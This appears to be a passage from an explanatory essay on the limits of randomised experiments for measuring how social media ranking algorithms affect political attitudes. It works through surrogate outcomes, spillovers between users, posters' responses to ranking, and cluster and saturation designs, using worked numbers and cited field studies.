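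New users today differ from the people who joined Facebook in 2008 or Twitter in 2010. Many are teenagers, and others have spent years on a different platform with its own algorithm. The experiment would measure the effect of one more algorithm on people who may already have used several. A new user also follows nobody, so a chronological feed would start out empty. The platform would have to suggest some accounts, and those suggestions would be recommendations too. Giving both groups the same initial list would keep them comparable, but the experiment would then not measure any effect of the list itself.

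Only the company could run such a trial properly, and it would have to keep some new users on a feed that probably makes them less active. Facebook has kept adverts from a group of its users for years, which shows that a company will accept this kind of loss when it wants the answer.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The alternative to waiting is to find a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. The calculation is simple:

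predicted late effect = effect on the surrogate × late change per unit of the surrogate

Suppose an algorithm leads people to follow two more partisan accounts in its first month, and older survey data link each extra account to a 0.03 SD shift in policy views two years later. The predicted two-year effect is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 SD.

The prediction assumes that the algorithm influences attitudes only through the accounts people follow, and that following an account causes the later shift. Neither assumption is likely to be entirely true. Recommended posts may persuade people who never follow anyone new, which would make the prediction too low. People who were already becoming more conservative may also follow more conservative accounts, which would make it too high. Combining several early measurements, such as follows, feed content and early changes in attitude, would capture more of the algorithm's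 influence but would not separate it from changes that were already under way.

The Google team's full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, describes a model that uses short-term measures to predict how people's response to adverts will change. The relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they led to were good predictors. The team could check the model's forecasts against completed long-term experiments, although it had only a few, since each took about three months. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advert system, but the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to model.

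Political researchers have almost no long experiments for testing whether a surrogate predicts long-run effects. They could start with similar changes, such as several ways of ranking hostile posts, and follow each group for a year or more. A surrogate that worked for those changes would still need a new test before anyone used it to predict the effects of recommending different accounts or adding news to a feed.

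## Effects on people outside the treatment group

When a company changes its ranking, it usually changes it for everyone. A trial on a few thousand people measures something different:

effect of a platform-wide change = average outcome if everyone gets the new ranking − average outcome if nobody does

effect in a trial = average outcome of the treatment group − average outcome of the control group, while almost everyone else keeps the old ranking

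The two effects are equal if no one's outcome depends on anyone else's assignment. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

The assumption that treating one person doesn't affect others is hard to defend on a social network. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which users who see more of a certain kind of content may share it with people outside the treatment group. They may also reply to those people or talk to them at dinner. People outside the treatment group can also influence those in it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone who moves to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and then reshared.

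### When the control group hears the news

Suppose a new ranking rule promotes a report that a proposed tax will cost more than the government promised. Anyone who hears about the report lowers their support for the tax by 10 points. Researchers apply the rule to a random half of the users in a town, then survey everyone.

| Group | Heard about the report | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|
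| Treatment group | 80% | −8 points |
| Control group, partly through treated friends | 50% | −5 points |
| Either group, if nobody had got the new rule | 20% | −2 points |

The rule lowered support by 6 points in the treatment group and by 3 points in the control group, so the difference measured in the trial is 3 points, half of the rule's effect on the treatment group.

In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) studied Facebook adverts about irregularities in municipal spending, which a Mexican NGO ran in the week before the 2018 local elections. In municipalities where the adverts targeted 80% of the electorate, governing parties with clean or nearly clean records gained 7 to 8 percentage points in the targeted areas and almost as much in the untargeted areas. The researchers could detect the effect because they also had municipalities with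 no adverts. Comparing only the targeted and untargeted areas would have suggested that the adverts barely worked.

Contamination on this scale is unlikely in the main feed experiments. About 15 million Facebook users saw the invitation to join the Meta project, and fewer than 1 in 600 of them took part in any one of these experiments. Unless friends tended to sign up together, a user with 300 friends would have had an average of fewer than 0.5 friends in the same experiment.

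Another limitation of these trials is that almost everyone a participant knows or reads stays on the old ranking. This is a serious problem for estimating the algorithm's effect on a whole country. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that it probably biases even the individual-level estimates towards zero. That seems too strong if those estimates are meant to show what happens when one person's feed changes and the rest of the platform does not, which the trials measure fairly well.

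### How posters respond

Creators, journalists and politicians notice which of their posts do well. If a trial moves 5,000 of a senator's million followers to a different feed, the senator's staff will probably not notice, but if the platform changes the ranking for everyone, they may notice within days and start writing differently. A small trial doesn't change what people post, and the treatment and control groups' feeds draw on the same posts, so comparing the groups cannot show the effect of such a change.

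Clementson (2026), in a November commentary titled *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which ranking favors some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that mixed findings about short-term persuasion are therefore compatible with serious risks to the wider information system. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram and the 2023 experiment on X measured how a ranked feed affects the person viewing it.

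The logic is sound, but it shows only that an effect on supply could exist alongside a null result, not that the effect is large or harmful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study by Frimer and others, who found that incivility among US politicians on Twitter rose by 23% and attributed the increase partly to positive feedback. The study was observational, and hostility between the parties was rising anyway, so it is difficult to tell how much of the increase came from Twitter's ranking.

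There is some randomised evidence, though not about politics, that people who post respond to feedback. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week test of Facebook Stories that gave some viewers a single thumbs-up or heart instead of a row of emojis. These viewers sent 24% fewer emoji replies and 11% more text replies. When Facebook randomised individual viewers, it could not detect a change in the emoji replies that creators received, because each creator had viewers in both groups. When it randomised whole clusters of users who interacted with one another, the emoji replies that creators received fell by 6.4%, and the number of people posting stories each day fell by 0.25% (95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.43%). The change in posting is tiny, and it concerns whether people post rather than what they say.

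Viewers can also change one another's feeds without writing anything new. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site where each participant clicked on an article and could then highlight it. Both actions moved the article up for later participants. In the strongest version of their model, a click with a highlight counts 101 times as much as a click alone, and only people on the same side of politics affect each other's rankings. People with extreme views highlight more, so their choices rise to the top, and more moderate people on their side read them too. In the experiment, a ranking that combined personalization with a strong reward for highlights led to more extreme and more polarized reading than a neutral ranking. The study did not measure attitudes.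 A trial that re-ranks one person's feed would miss this process, because one person's clicks hardly affect what anyone else sees.

Reactions like these could even reverse the result of a trial. Suppose that people on an algorithmic feed see 30 hostile political posts a day, and that each post widens the gap between their ratings of the two parties by 0.1 degrees. Participants who switch to a chronological feed see 20, so the trial finds that the gap narrows by 1 degree. The platform then switches everyone. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so campaigners start posting twice as often, and people now see 40 hostile posts a day:

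effect in the trial = (20 − 30) × 0.1 = −1 degree

effect of the platform-wide change = (40 − 30) × 0.1 = +1 degree

The trial correctly estimated the effect of switching one person to a chronological feed, but a legislator who used that estimate to justify switching everyone would have increased polarization.

### Whether platform-wide effects must be larger

Researchers often suggest that a change would have a larger effect across a whole platform than in a trial. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* suggests this about its own ranking rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue more generally that individual trials tend to underestimate effects on society, though they accept that trials can also overestimate them.

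The most striking example of an effect on people outside the treatment group comes from a nationwide experiment in which Facebook let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends.

The Mexican study is even more relevant because it measured persuasion rather than turnout. Clean governing parties gained 2 to 3 points in the targeted areas when the adverts targeted 20% of the electorate, compared with 7 to 8 points when they targeted 80%. Individual exposure was similar in both cases, so the extra gain probably came from other people having seen the adverts. The effects were also larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends. However, parties with bad records did not lose a statistically significant share of the vote, so not every message becomes more effective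 when more people see it.

Interference can also have the opposite effect when competition makes a trial overstate a treatment's impact. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which people influence their contacts, from competitive ones, in which a treatment affects rivals. For example, a senator who posts politely gains a lot of attention if a platform doubles only that senator's reach, but most of the gain disappears if every senator gets the same boost, because their relative positions stay the same.

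Karrer and colleagues found an overestimate of this kind on Facebook's job listings, where the company promoted jobs with few applicants. A test that randomised individual users suggested that applications to jobs with no previous applicants rose by 71.8%. A test that randomised whole commuting zones put the increase at 49.7%. In the first test, treated users applied to these jobs before the control group did, so the control group's later applications no longer counted as applications to jobs with no previous applicants.

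Competition for views can also change the sign of an estimated effect. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on the Chinese platform Weixin Channels. When they assigned half of the creators to it, the treated creators' videos took 56% of the views and reached a different mix of viewers. On one measure of engagement, the treated videos did significantly better than the control videos. But when the researchers ran the old and new algorithms in separate, closed-off parts of the platform, the new one did significantly worse.

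This reversal is a concern mainly for trials that randomise creators. Political experiments usually randomise viewers, and one person seeing a post doesn't stop another from seeing it. Competition still matters once posters react, as in the campaigner example. Opponents may react too. If an algorithm helps conservative activists win followers, liberal activists have a reason to post more.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Community Notes, a programme that attaches crowd-sourced fact-checks to posts on X, as an example of an intervention whose effect was probably overstated in trials. The programme looked effective in experiments, but a model of how misinformation spreads predicted that it would hardly change what people saw, because influential accounts can reach most of their audience before a note appears. Later observational work also found that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement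 with misinformation much.

Platform-wide effects can be several times larger than those measured in an experiment, but they are not necessarily larger. Amplification seems most likely when the content is new information that people want to pass on. It is much harder to predict when posters can learn to exploit a ranking rule. If a platform rewarded posts that a classifier rated as constructive, some politicians might become more constructive, while others might only learn which phrases score well.

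### Randomising clusters and regions

To measure spillovers, researchers can randomise groups of connected people instead of individuals. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed a way to do this on social networks:

1. Researchers map which users interact with one another.
2. An algorithm divides the users into clusters, keeping as many connections as possible inside them.
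3. The researchers randomly assign each cluster to the new ranking or the old one.
4. They compare outcomes between the two sets of clusters.

Facebook often runs a test on individuals at the same time as the test on clusters. Any difference between the two results is an estimate of the interference. Clusters never capture all of the interference, because some connections link people in different clusters. In the Stories test, only about 40% of connections fell inside a cluster. Using larger clusters captures more connections but leaves fewer clusters to compare.

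The cost in sample size can be high because people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. Compared with a trial on individuals, the number of people needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (people surveyed per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With 100 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.02 within clusters, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 ≈ 3. Detecting an effect of 0.027 SD without baseline measures would then take about 64,000 people per group instead of 21,500. Surveying more people in each cluster soon adds little, because at that correlation a cluster can't provide more information than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 independent people. The study would therefore need at least 430 clusters per group, however many people it surveyed in each.

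Access is just as difficult, because academics would need data on the network and the power to change feeds for whole clusters, including people who never volunteered. In practice, that means working with the company. Companies already use the method. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that it substantially reduced contamination in a test of sharing on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise the Meta collaboration for randomising individuals when such methods were available. Researchers without a company partner can randomise existing communities, such as forums on Reddit, or build feeds for groups of users on an open platform.

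A saturation design also varies the share of people treated in each group. Enríquez and colleagues randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have 0%, 20% or 80% of the electorate targeted, then randomly chose which areas within them would get the adverts. This allowed three comparisons:

- Targeted areas with municipalities that had no adverts, for the effect of being targeted, including any influence from neighbours.
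- Untargeted areas in the treated municipalities with municipalities that had no adverts, for the spillover alone.
- The same kind of area at 20% and at 80%, for the effect of treating more of the people around it.

The researchers measured the results with official vote counts, so they did not need to survey anyone about their vote. They also did not need Facebook to change its ranking, because anyone can buy adverts. But the campaign had to reach 2.7 million people. *All Eyes on Them* describes a similar campaign in Colombia that drew on 698 municipalities and reached 4.4 million. Adverts add content to a feed, so these experiments cannot show what a different ranking algorithm would do.

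### Randomising creators as well as viewers

Neither design captures much of the response by national politicians and large media outlets, whose audiences are spread across many clusters. The Mexican study found no sign that politicians or the media reacted to the adverts, but the adverts ran for only the last week of the campaign.

To measure how creators respond to a new algorithm, researchers have to separate creators as well as viewers. Zhan and colleagues divided both the viewers and the creators on Weixin Channels into three groups, and viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own group. One group used the new algorithm, one used the old one, and the third was used for an ordinary test on creators. The experiment covered about a million videos over eight days.

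Zhan and colleagues consider this design impractical for routine use. Each test takes up a large part of the platform, which leaves fewer people for other tests. Viewers have fewer videos to choose from, creators reach fewer people, and engineers must maintain several versions of the system. The results may still not apply to the whole platform, because a market a third of the size can behave differently.

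Politics adds a further difficulty. A senator who could reach only a third of voters would object, and one who posted to all three worlds would have mixed incentives. Eight days is also too short for people to learn a new style of posting. A platform could instead randomise whole countries, since most politicians' audiences live in one country, and keep the rankings different for a year or more. With 15 countries per group and the same correlation of 0.02, the smallest effect on attitudes that such a study could reliably detect without baseline measures would be about:

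2.8 × √(2 ÷ (15 × 50)) ≈ 0.14 SD

That effect is larger than those in the main experiments on individuals. Changes in what politicians post might be easier to detect because researchers can compare posts from before and after the change without surveying anyone.
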